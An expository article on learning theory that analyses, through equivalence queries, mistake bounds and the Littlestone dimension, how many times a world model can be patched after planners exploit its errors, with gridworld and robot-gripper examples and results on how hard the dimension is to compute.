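# Mistake Bounds and Equivalence Queries: When Patching Model Exploits One at a Time Must End

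## The patching loop written as a learning game

A world model is a program that predicts what a real system does next, given the system's current state and an action. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to plan. A planner searches through sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one with the highest predicted return, meaning the total reward collected along the way. If the model overestimates the return of some plans, the search tends to pick those plans. An exploit is a plan that does well in the model but worse in reality because the model mispredicts something along it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) dates the phrase "model exploitation" to about 2018, and defines exploitability by whether the model and reality rank two policies in opposite orders. Control engineers had already described the behaviour in the 1990s.

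*RENEW* (2026) describes the usual defence against model exploits as pessimism, in which the designer penalises plans that enter regions where the model is uncertain. The alternative is to repair the model with data from the places where it is wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) outlines a typical version. Engineers run the planner in the real environment, collect the trajectories on which it failed, mix them into the training data and finetune the model on the mixture. The planner then searches the repaired model and may well find another error to exploit. Much of the theory on whether such a loop must end, and after how many repairs, goes back to two papers published back to back in the journal *Machine Learning* in 1988, neither of which is about planning.

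### A simulator with a wrong wall

A robot moves on a grid of three columns and three rows. It starts in the bottom-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right one. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 10. A move into a wall still subtracts the point but leaves the robot where it is. The real room has a single wall, on the bottom row, between the middle and right columns. The simulator places that wall one row too high.

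In the simulator the bottom row is clear, so the planner returns "east, east", with a predicted return of 8. The real robot makes the first move, bumps into the wall on the second and finishes with −2. Someone adds the missing wall to the simulator, which now contains one real wall and one imaginary one. The planner can no longer cross on the bottom or the middle row, so it sends the robot round by the top. This route takes six moves, and its predicted and actual returns are both 4. The simulator is still wrong, because the imaginary wall hides a four-move route through the middle row that is worth 6, but it looks fixed to anyone watching.

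To turn this into a learning problem, we must specify which simulators were possible. Suppose the builders know everything about the room except which of the twelve borders between neighbouring cells carry a wall. The model class is the set of candidate models assumed to include the true system, and here it has $2^{12} = 4096$ members. Learning theorists call it the hypothesis class or concept class. The target is the candidate that describes the real room correctly. An input is a pair of a cell and a move, and the model's output is the next cell. A counterexample is an input on which the current model and the target disagree, usually given with the correct answer, such as "from the bottom-middle cell, going east, the robot stays put". The version space is the set of candidates that agree with every counterexample seen so far, and the bump shrinks it from 4096 members to 2048.

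The setting is realizable if the target belongs to the model class, as we assume here. If the room had contained a one-way door, no arrangement of ordinary walls would have matched it, and the class would have been misspecified, in the sense used in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018).

Even in this toy example, the number of counterexamples is bounded. Each one settles one border permanently, provided that later repairs don't change that border, so the room can produce at most twelve, whatever the planner does.

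### Two protocols

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied algorithms that identify an unknown set by putting questions to a teacher. Her example is poker, where the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query picks one pair of hands and asks whether it belongs. An equivalence query submits a complete rule for which hand wins, and the teacher either accepts the rule or produces a pair of hands on which it fails. A world model has more than two possible outputs, but the game carries over. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, state it for an arbitrary set of labels, and the label can just as well be a next state. They have deployed systems in mind, which companies release, watch and update. With $c$ for the target, the equivalence-query protocol runs as follows:

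1. The learner submits a whole model $h$.
2. If $h = c$, the teacher accepts and the game ends.
3. Otherwise the teacher returns a counterexample: an input $x$ with $h(x) \neq c(x)$, together with the correct answer $c(x)$.
4. The learner repairs its model and returns to step 1.

The teacher may choose any counterexample, and Angluin counts a method as successful only if it works for every choice. This requirement fits a planner, which selects errors by the reward they offer, regardless of how instructive they are.

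In the other 1988 paper the inputs come one at a time. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, divides learning into trials:

1. The learner receives an input $x$.
2. The learner predicts $c(x)$.
3. The learner finds out whether the prediction was right, and may change its model before the next trial.

Littlestone's answers are all 0 or 1, so learning that an answer is wrong also reveals the correct one. This doesn't work when there are nine cells to choose from. For the same reason, step 3 has to include the true next state for world models.

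For a learning algorithm $A$ and a target $f$, Littlestone writes $M_A(f)$ for the largest number of mistakes that $A$ makes on any sequence of inputs, and $M_A(C)$ for the largest value of $M_A(f)$ over all targets $f$ in the class $C$. A mistake bound is any number at least as large as $M_A(C)$. The learner never exceeds it, even if an adversary picks the inputs and their order. Because the bound holds for every sequence, it doesn't show when the mistakes will occur. The adversary can repeat one harmless input a million times before presenting a new one, so a loop with a mistake bound of twelve can run for a year without a mistake and then fail.

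A patching loop fits either description. The planner has access to the whole model and searches for a place where it is too optimistic, which resembles an equivalence query. When the robot executes the plan, each state and action it passes through is one of Littlestone's trials, and the model predicts most of the outcomes correctly and occasionally gets one wrong.

The choice of description makes little difference, because Littlestone showed how to convert a learner for either protocol into a learner for the other. At any moment, a deterministic learner $A$ that predicts one input at a time has a definite answer it would give to each possible next input. These answers form a function, which Littlestone calls the current hypothesis, and one can submit that function as an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, one feeds it to $A$ as the next input. $A$ gets it wrong, because the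 submitted function consisted of $A$'s own answers. $A$ then receives the correction and updates, and its new hypothesis becomes the next query. Each counterexample causes $A$ to make one mistake, so there are at most $M_A(f)$ counterexamples and at most $M_A(f) + 1$ queries.

In the opposite direction, an algorithm that makes equivalence queries can be used to predict inputs as they arrive. The predictor uses the algorithm's latest submission for every input and gives the algorithm no feedback while the predictions are right. When a prediction is wrong, the predictor returns that input as the counterexample to the algorithm's query and switches to the next submission. Each mistake answers one query, so the number of mistakes is at most the number of queries.

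The step from predictions to queries can fail when submissions must come from the model class, as Angluin mostly requires. The function that records $A$'s answers may not be in the class (in the gridworld, it may not correspond to any arrangement of walls). The bounds for the two protocols can then differ, sometimes greatly.

The extra "+1" arises because the query that the teacher accepts produces no counterexample, so a learner that receives $d$ counterexamples may need $d + 1$ queries. Chase and Freitag (2019), in *Bounds in Query Learning*, count queries, so their restatement of Littlestone's result has $d + 1$ where his own count of mistakes has $d$. For patching, it is more natural to count counterexamples, because each one represents a real-world failure followed by a repair. Below, a bound of $d$ always means at most $d$ counterexamples, and hence up to $d + 1$ submitted models. With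 this count, the conversions leave the bound unchanged in both directions.

### From an exploit to a wrong transition

Neither protocol involves returns or plans. The learner needs a specific input on which the model is wrong, but an exploit shows up only as a lower total reward than the model predicted, such as −2 points instead of 8. If the system is deterministic and the reward function is known, this gap guarantees that such an input exists, and it can be found from the log of the run.

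Let the plan be the actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$ from a known start state $s_0$. Write $M$ for the model and $T$ for the real system, each of which maps a state and an action to a next state. The model's path is $\hat{s}_0 = s_0$, $\hat{s}_i = M(\hat{s}_{i-1}, a_i)$, and the real path is $s_i = T(s_{i-1}, a_i)$. Both returns add up the same reward function $r$ along their own path:

$$\hat{G} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} r(\hat{s}_{i-1}, a_i, \hat{s}_i), \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{H} r(s_{i-1}, a_i, s_i).$$

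If $\hat{G} \neq G$, the two paths must differ at some step, because identical paths would give identical sums. Let $k$ be the first step with $\hat{s}_k \neq s_k$. Then $\hat{s}_{k-1} = s_{k-1}$, so $M$ and $T$ received the same input $(s_{k-1}, a_k)$ and gave different outputs. That input is a counterexample, and its correct output is the state $s_k$ in the robot's log.

If the log contains the full state, comparing the two paths step by step is enough to find $k$. Only the first split is conclusive, because the model's path then continues from a state the robot was never in, and later mismatches may all result from that one error. Looking for more errors in the same run requires restarting the model from states the robot actually visited.

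Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, in *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning*, build this step into an algorithm. It executes the plan one action at a time, stops at the first transition that differs from the prediction, passes that transition to a query learner, and plans the next problem with the model the learner returns. Each failed plan gives the learner one counterexample, so the learner's bound on counterexamples is also a bound on faulty plans. They call this setting mistake-bounded planning.

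Both conditions matter. If the reward function is a guess, the total reward can fall short of the prediction even on a path that the model predicted perfectly. In a random system, a single bad run may be bad luck. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, give a probabilistic substitute: if a policy's predicted and true expected returns differ by more than a set tolerance, executing the policy will, with high probability, reach a state and action that the model currently mispredicts.

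Every exploit yields at least one counterexample, but counterexamples can also occur without exploits. A model can send the robot along the wrong cells and still get the total right, for instance when the real path happens to be equally long. That run contains a counterexample, but nobody would call the plan an exploit.

### When the planner stops finding anything

A planner checks a model less thoroughly than Angluin's teacher, which accepts a model only if it is exactly right. The planner reveals only the errors that lie on the plan it chooses. The imaginary wall in the middle row made a route look worse than it was, so the planner avoided that route and no run tested the error. The loop ended after one counterexample out of a possible twelve, with 2048 candidates still in the version space.

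The protocol of Braverman and colleagues allows this. The environment may accept a model as sufficient before the learner has identified the target; the only firm requirement is that it accept a fully correct model. Mehta and colleagues go further and make partial knowledge the aim. They call a model adequate if all its transitions are real and it contains a working plan for every goal that has one. On a city map, any set of roads that connects the places of interest is adequate, even if many other roads are missing. They do not consider plan length, so the robot's detour over the top row does not count as a failure by their standard.

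A bound on counterexamples is therefore an upper limit on exploits, and the real number may be far smaller. This is only limited reassurance, because which errors are harmless depends on the reward. Suppose the operators now reward the robot for staying in the centre cell. It has no "wait" action, but in the simulator it can stand still by pushing east against the imaginary wall, and the planner will find this plan. The real robot rolls into the next cell. The model has not changed, but an error that was harmless in the first task is now an exploit. The limit of twelve still covers both tasks together, because it does not depend on the reward.

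### What the bounds assume

All of these guarantees assume that the target belongs to the model class, the reports are correct, and the learner uses every reported error in the repair.

The proofs rely on realizability, the assumption that the target is in the class. A typical proof shows that each counterexample shrinks the set of remaining candidates by some amount, and that the shrinking has to stop because the target is never eliminated. If the target is outside the class, every candidate may be eliminated, and the errors can continue without limit.

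A false report does similar damage. If the robot's wheels slip at an open border and the log records a wall, the repair removes the target from the version space, and from then on every model that agrees with the reports is wrong. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and proposed testing the submitted model on randomly drawn, correctly labelled cases instead, though the final model is then only probably approximately correct. Her remedy addresses the mistake of accepting a model too early. That mistake matters less for the count of repairs, because it only leaves some errors undiscovered, while a single false counterexample can void the bound.

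The remaining assumption, that the learner receives each counterexample and carries out its update, is the easiest to break without noticing. A bound holds only for a particular learner with a particular update rule. If the operators record a failed run but never pass it to the learner, the planner can propose the same plan again, and the repeat counts as a new failure. Finetuning can break the assumption less obviously. Training on a mixture of old data and new failures, as in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, lowers the model's error on the reported transitions but does not force the model to reproduce them. If the simulator loses the bottom wall while the network is learning another border, the robot will drive into that wall again, and the fact that there are only twelve borders no longer limits the number of failures.

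## Computing the largest number of exploits a model class allows

The gridworld's limit of twelve was easy to find because each counterexample settles one border without affecting the other eleven. In most model classes, one observation bears on many candidates at once, and the number of repairs depends on which model the builders submit next.

In one example, a robot arm's gripper holds any load up to its rated weight plus a margin. The builders know only that the margin is a whole number of grams from 0 to 1,023, so they have 1,024 candidate simulators. Simulator $h_m$ predicts that the gripper holds $x$ grams above the rated weight if $x \le m$, and drops the load otherwise. Reward grows with the weight delivered, so the planner always loads the most weight that the current simulator predicts the gripper will hold.

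### Striking out one candidate at a time

The simplest repair rule is to submit any candidate that agrees with every report so far. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, call this rule Consistent and show that the loop ends after at most $|H| - 1$ counterexamples, where $|H|$ is the number of candidates in the class $H$. This is because each counterexample rules out at least the submitted candidate but never the target.

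The gripper can reach this limit. Suppose its real margin is 0 and the builders start with the most optimistic simulator, $h_{1023}$. The planner adds 1,023 grams and the gripper drops the load. This drop refutes only $h_{1023}$, because every other candidate predicted it. The builders then submit $h_{1022}$, the planner adds 1,022 grams, and the gripper drops that load too. By the time they reach $h_0$, the gripper has dropped 1,023 loads. Each repair was correct and used all the evidence, but the builders needed so many because they always submitted the most optimistic remaining candidate, and the planner tested it at the one load where all the others predicted a drop.

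The limit $|H| - 1$ is a worst case, and for some classes the maximum is far lower. In the gridworld, the same rule stops after at most 12 counterexamples, although the class has 4,096 members.

### Taking a vote

The builders do much better if they submit a model that predicts, for each input, whatever most of the surviving candidates predict, breaking ties either way. Littlestone calls this the halving algorithm, and the idea goes back to a 1972 paper by Barzdin and Freivald.

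The proof of its bound is short. Let $V_t$ be the version space after $t$ counterexamples, so that $V_0 = H$. Suppose the majority model is wrong on an input $x$. The candidates that survive are the ones that gave the correct answer at $x$, and these made up at most half of $V_t$, since otherwise the vote would have gone their way. Hence $|V_{t+1}| \le |V_t|/2$, and after $M$ counterexamples

$$|V_M| \le \frac{|H|}{2^M}.$$

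The target is still in $V_M$, so $|V_M| \ge 1$. It follows that $2^M \le |H|$, or $M \le \log_2 |H|$.

For the 1,024 simulators, this gives 10 counterexamples instead of 1,023. If ties count as "holds", the first majority model is $h_{512}$. The planner adds 512 grams, the gripper drops them, and the margins from 0 to 511 remain. The next models are $h_{256}$, $h_{128}$ and so on, and the tenth drop leaves only $h_0$.

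The argument still works when a world model has more than two possible outputs, as it usually does. For each input, the builders submit the most common prediction among the candidates. If that prediction is wrong, at most half of the candidates had the right answer, because no other answer was more common than the one submitted. Littlestone also points out that the bound still holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes, which suits a patching loop in which the builders hear only about failed runs.

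Yet $\log_2 |H|$ can be far too high. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 tiles on a factory floor gives way under the robot. There are again 1,024 candidates, one for each tile. For each tile, 1,023 of them predict that it holds, so the majority model predicts that every tile holds. The first time a tile gives way, the builders know the target. The class therefore allows only one counterexample, although the bound is ten, so the size of a class does not determine how many mistakes an adversary can force.

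### Mistake trees

An adversary who picks the inputs to force as many mistakes as possible can plan ahead with a binary tree. Each internal node is labeled with an input and has two edges leading down, one for each answer. The tree is complete, meaning that every path from the root to a leaf passes through the same number of inputs, called the depth. The class $H$ shatters the tree if, for every path, some candidate in $H$ gives all the answers along it. Littlestone calls such trees mistake trees.

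The Littlestone dimension of $H$, written $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$, is the depth of the deepest tree that $H$ shatters. A class with a single candidate has dimension 0, because no input can split it. By convention, the empty class has dimension −1.

If the gripper's margin lies between 0 and 7 grams, there are eight candidates, $h_0$ to $h_7$, and seven loads on which they can disagree. Learning theorists call such functions thresholds, because each one switches its answer at a single point along the line. Their deepest tree has three levels:

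- The root carries the load of 4 grams. If the gripper drops it, the margin is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the gripper holds it, the margin is 4, 5, 6 or 7.
- Below "drops" stands the load of 2 grams, which separates the margins 0 and 1 from 2 and 3. Below "holds" stands the load of 6 grams, which separates 4 and 5 from 6 and 7.
- The four nodes on the last level carry 1, 3, 5 and 7 grams. Each one separates the two margins that remain.

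Each of the eight leaves corresponds to a different candidate. For example, the path "holds 4, drops 6, holds 5" ends at $h_5$. A tree of depth 4 would need 16 different candidates, one for each leaf, because the paths to any two leaves split at some input and require opposite answers there. There are only eight candidates, so the dimension is exactly 3. The same counting argument shows that $\mathrm{Ldim}(H) \le \log_2 |H|$ for every finite class.

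Littlestone proved that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ mistakes. The adversary presents the input at the root, waits for the prediction and declares the opposite answer correct. It then follows the edge with that answer and repeats this at the next node. After $d$ levels the learner has made $d$ mistakes. Because $H$ shatters the tree, some candidate gives all the declared answers, and this candidate is the target.

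A real gripper's margin is fixed from the start, but the argument still holds when the adversary chooses the target last, because a deterministic learner's predictions can be worked out in advance. The adversary can simulate the whole game, see which leaf it reaches, and fix that candidate as the target before the first trial. This doesn't work against a learner that makes random choices. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proved that a randomised version of the dimension gives the best possible expected number of mistakes for such learners.

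Chase and Freitag give the same proof for equivalence queries, where the teacher returns the input at the current node as the counterexample. The proof holds for any function the learner submits, so choosing models more cleverly does not help.

### A repair rule that reaches the limit

Littlestone also found a learner, the standard optimal algorithm, that never makes more than $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ mistakes. Like halving, it keeps the version space $V$ and splits it at each input $x$ into $V_x^0$ and $V_x^1$, the candidates that answer 0 and those that answer 1. It then predicts the answer of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas halving predicts the answer of the part with more candidates.

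Suppose that $V$ has dimension $d$ and the algorithm is wrong on $x$. If the surviving part still had dimension $d$, the other part would have dimension at least $d$ too, because the algorithm predicts the label whose part has the larger dimension. Each part would then shatter a tree of depth $d$. Joining these two trees under a new root labeled $x$ would give a tree of depth $d + 1$ that $V$ shatters, contradicting the assumption that $V$ has dimension $d$. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. The dimension starts at $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ and cannot fall below 0 while the target remains in $V$, so the algorithm makes at most $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ mistakes.

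Together, the two proofs show that the Littlestone dimension is the best possible mistake bound. The conversion between the two protocols shows that it is also the smallest limit on counterexamples that a repair rule can guarantee, as long as the rule may submit any function.

The argument with the new root also gives a way to compute the dimension. For a class with at least two candidates,

$$\mathrm{Ldim}(H) = 1 + \max_x \min\bigl(\mathrm{Ldim}(H_x^0),\, \mathrm{Ldim}(H_x^1)\bigr).$$

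The adversary looks for an input at which both answers leave plenty of room for further mistakes. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, apply this recursion to thresholds. If $s$ consecutive thresholds remain, an input splits them into groups of $s_1$ and $s - s_1$, and the adversary can choose any such split. Writing $L(s)$ for the dimension,

$$L(1) = 0, \qquad L(s) = 1 + \max_{1 \le s_1 < s} \min\bigl(L(s_1),\, L(s - s_1)\bigr).$$

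An even split is best, and the solution is $L(s) = \lfloor \log_2 s \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

With this formula the algorithm is easy to run by hand on the eight thresholds. At a load of $x$ grams, $x$ candidates predict a drop and $8 - x$ predict that the gripper holds. At 3 grams these groups have sizes 3 and 5 and dimensions 1 and 2, so the algorithm predicts "holds". At 4 grams both groups have dimension 2, and if ties also go to "holds", the first submitted model is $h_4$. The following run has $h_0$ as its target:

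| Submitted model | Counterexample | Margins still possible | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 |
| $h_4$ | drops 4 grams | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | drops 2 grams | 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | drops 1 gram | 0 | 0 |
| $h_0$ | none | 0 | 0 |

A single mistake can also lower the dimension by more than one. If the real margin is 5 grams, the first counterexample to $h_4$ has to be "holds 5 grams". That leaves the margins 5, 6 and 7, which have dimension 1. The next model is $h_6$, and the second counterexample, "drops 6 grams", leaves 5 as the only possible margin.

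For the full range of 1,024 margins the dimension is 10, so halving is optimal. A planner may find fewer exploits than the dimension allows, because it misses errors that make the model too pessimistic, as it did with the imaginary wall. Builders who submit $h_0$ first will never see a dropped load, whatever the real margin is.

### Adding up independent parts

A simulator often has several unknown parts that do not affect one another. Daga and Ramu show that the dimension of a combined class is the sum of the dimensions of its two component classes when these describe behaviour on separate sets of inputs and every combination of the two is possible.

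For the lower bound, the adversary takes a tree for the first class and attaches a copy of a tree for the second class below each leaf. For the upper bound, the builders can run a separate optimal learner for each part, so every counterexample is a mistake by exactly one learner.

This explains why the gridworld's limit is 12. Each of its twelve borders is a class of two candidates, wall or no wall, and has dimension 1. If the gridworld robot also has the gripper with 1,024 possible margins, the combined limit is $12 + 10 = 22$. If some combinations of the parts are impossible, the sum is still an upper bound, because the separate learners work as before.

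### Four classes compared

Halving is not always optimal. Littlestone gives a counterexample with eight inputs, $a_1$ to $a_8$, and nine candidates. The first five candidates each output 1 on a different one of the inputs $a_1$ to $a_5$ and 0 everywhere else. The other four output 0 on $a_1$ to $a_5$ and 1 on $a_6$, and together they cover all four combinations of outputs on $a_7$ and $a_8$.

Suppose the first input is $a_6$. Five candidates answer 0 and four answer 1, so halving predicts 0. If the right answer is 1, four candidates remain and halving can make two more mistakes, on $a_7$ and $a_8$, for a total of three. The standard optimal algorithm instead predicts the answer whose group of candidates has the higher dimension. The group of five has dimension 1 and the group of four has dimension 2, so it predicts 1. If that is wrong, five candidates remain and it can make only one more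 mistake. Either way, its total never exceeds two.

A better-known measure of a class is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its candidates produce every possible combination of answers on that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Manurangsi (2022) explains in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* that the VC dimension determines, to within a constant factor, how many randomly drawn examples a learner needs to become probably approximately correct.

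The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. Given a set that the class shatters, one can build a mistake tree by placing the first input of the set at the root, the second at both nodes of the next level, the third at all four nodes below, and so on. Every path through this tree fits some candidate. For finite classes this gives

$$\mathrm{VC}(H) \le \mathrm{Ldim}(H) \le \log_2 |H|.$$

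| Model class | Size | $\log_2$ of size | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Most mistakes by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on seven points | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Singletons on $N \ge 2$ points | $N$ | $\log_2 N$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All functions on $n$ points | $2^n$ | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Littlestone's nine functions on eight points | 9 | about 3.17 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the class of singletons, each candidate answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, as in the example of the floor with one weak tile. The dimension of this class is 1 however many tiles the floor has. Whichever tile the adversary places at the root, the answer "gives way" leaves only one candidate, and one candidate cannot support another level on that side of the tree. A complete tree therefore cannot be deeper than 1.

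The builders need only one counterexample here because they can submit "no tile gives way", which is not one of the candidates. Angluin showed that a learner who may submit only candidates can need 1,023 queries on a floor of 1,024 tiles. When choosing a repair rule, it therefore matters whether the rule may submit hypotheses outside the candidates.

Thresholds show the opposite gap. Their VC dimension is 1 for any number of loads, because no candidate drops a lighter load and holds a heavier one, so the class cannot shatter any pair. Their Littlestone dimension, however, grows with the logarithm of the number of loads. A few random test loads are enough to find a simulator that is right about most loads, but a planner chooses loads at the edge of what the simulator allows, where a nearly correct threshold is wrong. A low VC dimension, or a good score on random test data, is therefore weak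 evidence about how many exploits are still to come.

### Long chains of thresholds

Thresholds are more than a convenient example, because every class with a very large Littlestone dimension contains a long chain of them. A chain of length $k$ consists of candidates $h_1, \dots, h_k$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that $h_i(x_j) = 1$ exactly when $i \le j$. The rest of the class can be arbitrarily complicated. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) brought the connection into learning theory from mathematical logic, where Shelah and later Hodges had studied the same quantities under other names. If $k$ is the length of the longest chain and the dimension is positive and finite, then

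$$\lfloor \log_2 \mathrm{Ldim}(H) \rfloor \;\le\; k \;\le\; 2^{\mathrm{Ldim}(H)+1} - 1.$$

The right-hand inequality is more useful to a builder. If a class has a chain of length $k$, its dimension is at least $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor$, by the same repeated splitting as for the gripper. Any cut-off produces such a chain, for example the payload at which a gripper fails or the slope at which wheels begin to slip. If a simulator distinguishes a million values of the cut-off, an adversary can force at least 19 counterexamples from this one parameter. If the cut-off can be any real number, the chains can be arbitrarily long, so the dimension is infinite.

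The guarantee is much weaker in the other direction. The inequality guarantees only that a class of dimension 1,000 contains a chain of length 9, so failing to find a long chain is poor evidence that few repairs will be needed.

One can write a class as a table with a row for each candidate simulator and a column for each input. Swapping the rows and columns gives the dual class, where the learner tries to identify a hidden input by predicting how one simulator after another would answer on it. Chains keep their length under this swap, so a class has finite Littlestone dimension exactly when its dual does. However, this argument gave a very large bound, allowing a class whose dual has dimension $d^*$ to have dimension up to $2^{2^{O(d^*)}}$.

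Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, removed one of the exponentials in November 2026. They proved that

$$\mathrm{Ldim}(H) \le \tfrac{3}{2} \cdot 9^{\,d^*}.$$

Only the base 9 could be improved, because the class of all functions on $2^d$ points has dimension $2^d$ and its dual has dimension $d$. The first version of Hatami and Lalov's paper had a weaker bound, with $d^*$ squared in the exponent. The mathematician Yuval Filmus gave that version to ChatGPT, which produced the proof of the stronger bound. Hatami and Lalov then checked and rewrote the proof.

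For a patching loop, the result is mainly a fallback for when the dual is easier to analyse than the class itself. The dual of the eight thresholds has dimension 2, so the formula gives an upper bound of 121 counterexamples, but the true limit is 3.

### How hard the dimension is to compute

Short arguments settle the dimension of thresholds, singletons and independent parts. For an irregular class somebody has to compute it. Suppose that the class comes as a complete table of every candidate's answer to every input. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, turn the recursion into an algorithm. To decide whether the dimension is at most $d$, it tries every input as the root, splits the candidates by their answers, and checks whether either part has dimension at most $d - 1$. If $X$ is the set of inputs, this takes on the order of

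$$|H| \cdot (2|X|)^d$$

steps. Since $d$ never exceeds $\log_2 |H|$, the total for a table of size $n$ is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

That is still far too slow for large classes. For the gripper's 1,024 candidates, 1,023 loads and dimension 10, the formula gives about $10^{36}$ steps, although the threshold formula gives the dimension immediately. Daga and Ramu computed the dimensions of classes of intervals to check their theorems, but used the plain recursion only up to 16 points. For more points, they used shortcuts specific to intervals.

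A much faster general method probably does not exist. Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed that even estimating the Littlestone dimension within a certain constant factor takes nearly as long as their exact algorithm. Their result assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, the standard conjecture that 3SAT, a well-known logic problem, takes exponential time even for algorithms that use random numbers. Manurangsi later showed, under a stronger conjecture of the same kind, that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension to within a factor that grows more slowly than $\log n$. A program that answers "one" for every class already achieves a factor of $\log n$.

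Using the VC dimension instead does not avoid the problem, because Manurangsi's result covers both dimensions. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and Tale (2025) also proved, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension*, that the naive algorithm for the VC dimension, which takes time exponential in the number of inputs, is essentially the best possible under the exponential time hypothesis.

Computing the Littlestone dimension is easier when the class is given as a table, but a real simulator is a program with adjustable parameters, and nobody writes out its answers for every setting. For classes given as programs, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Manurangsi and Rubinstein add that it is already NP-hard to tell whether the dimension is 0, which is the case when the parameters make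 no difference to the predictions.

Manurangsi and Rubinstein conclude that no efficient learner can compute its exact optimal mistake bound for every class, though an efficient learner might still play optimally without knowing the number. For some classes, the adversary also has no fast way to find the worst input at every step, because such a method could be used to build the whole mistake tree and read off its depth. Manurangsi and Rubinstein wonder whether this makes the mistake-bound model too pessimistic. It may be too pessimistic for the loop as well, since a planner also has limited computing time and is not trying to prolong the game.

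The repair rules require heavy computation for a related reason. The standard optimal algorithm has to compare two dimensions for every prediction, and *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) looks for simpler learners for this reason. Halving only has to compare the sizes of two groups, but Angluin considered it infeasible in most domains to list the survivors explicitly. Without a list, the learner must find another way to count the parameter settings that fit the reports.

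Instead of taking a vote, engineers usually refit the model to the data and use whichever candidate comes out. *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (Wu, 2026) examines whether many such refits could replace the vote. In this setting the learner knows all $T$ inputs in advance and can request the best-fitting candidate for any weighting of the data. There are $N$ candidates, so halving makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. Wu proved that any learner restricted to a polynomial number of refits will, on some classes, make on the order of $\sqrt{T \log_2 N}$ mistakes on average. With 10,000 inputs and $2^{100}$ candidates, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor, compared with at most 100 for halving. Such learners therefore can't have a general guarantee as good as halving's. However, Wu constructed the hard classes for the proof, so the result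 does not show that refitting does this badly on any particular family of simulators.

For classes with a suitable structure, a fast rule can have its own mistake bound, so nobody has to compute the dimension. Littlestone's main example is the Winnow algorithm. Suppose the builders record 1,000 yes-or-no properties of every object, and the gripper drops any object that has at least one of three of these properties, but the builders don't know which three. Halving would need at most 27 counterexamples, but it would have to poll all of the roughly 166 million possible triples.

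Winnow instead keeps one weight for each property, starting at 1. It predicts a drop if the weights of the object's properties add up to more than 500, half the number of properties. When it wrongly predicts that the gripper will hold an object, it doubles the weights of that object's properties. When it wrongly predicts a drop, it sets those weights to zero. For $k$ troublesome properties out of $n$, Littlestone proved that Winnow makes at most $2k \log_2 n + 2$ mistakes, which comes to 61 here. He also proved that no learner can guarantee fewer than $k \lfloor \log_2 (n/k) \rfloor$, which comes to 24. Winnow may therefore need more than twice as many repairs as the best possible learner, but each repair changes at most 1,000 weights.

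## Telling whether the exploits can go on without end

The gripper's margin was a whole number of grams below a known limit, so the builders could list every possible value. Most physical quantities vary continuously, and a single unknown cut-off on a continuous quantity makes the Littlestone dimension infinite, so no one limit on the number of counterexamples holds for every target. This does not settle whether the exploits of one particular robot must end.

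### A catch distance that can be any real number

Suppose the gripper catches a box exactly when it closes at most $c$ metres from the box. The builders know everything else about the robot, but as far as they know, $c$ could be any real number between 0 and 1. Candidate $h_c$ predicts a catch at distance $x$ exactly when $x \le c$.

These candidates are thresholds again, so the VC dimension is still 1. An adversary can nevertheless refute every model the builders submit. It starts with the distance $x_1 = 1/2$. Whatever the submitted model predicts at $x_k$, the adversary declares the opposite, and then moves to

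$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} x_k + 4^{-k} & \text{after declaring a catch at } x_k,\\ x_k - 4^{-k} & \text{after declaring a miss at } x_k.\end{cases}$$

If the builders always submit the middle of the remaining range, the game begins like this (in metres, rounded):

| Range still possible | Submitted $c$ | Tested distance | Prediction | Declared result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | catch | miss |
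| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | catch | miss |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | miss | catch |
| 0.1875 to 0.25 | 0.2188 | 0.2031 | catch | miss |
| 0.1875 to 0.2031 | 0.1953 | 0.1992 | miss | catch |

An interval of possible values always remains, so the adversary can always continue. This proves only that the number of counterexamples has no upper bound. For one real gripper to produce an endless run, a single value of $c$ has to fit all of the infinitely many answers.

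Such a value exists because the steps shrink. After testing $x_k$, the adversary moves away by $4^{-k}$, and all its later moves add up to only $4^{-k}/3$. The tested distances therefore converge to a limit at least $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 4^{-k}$ away from $x_k$, on the side that the declared answer requires. A gripper with this catch distance gives every declared answer.

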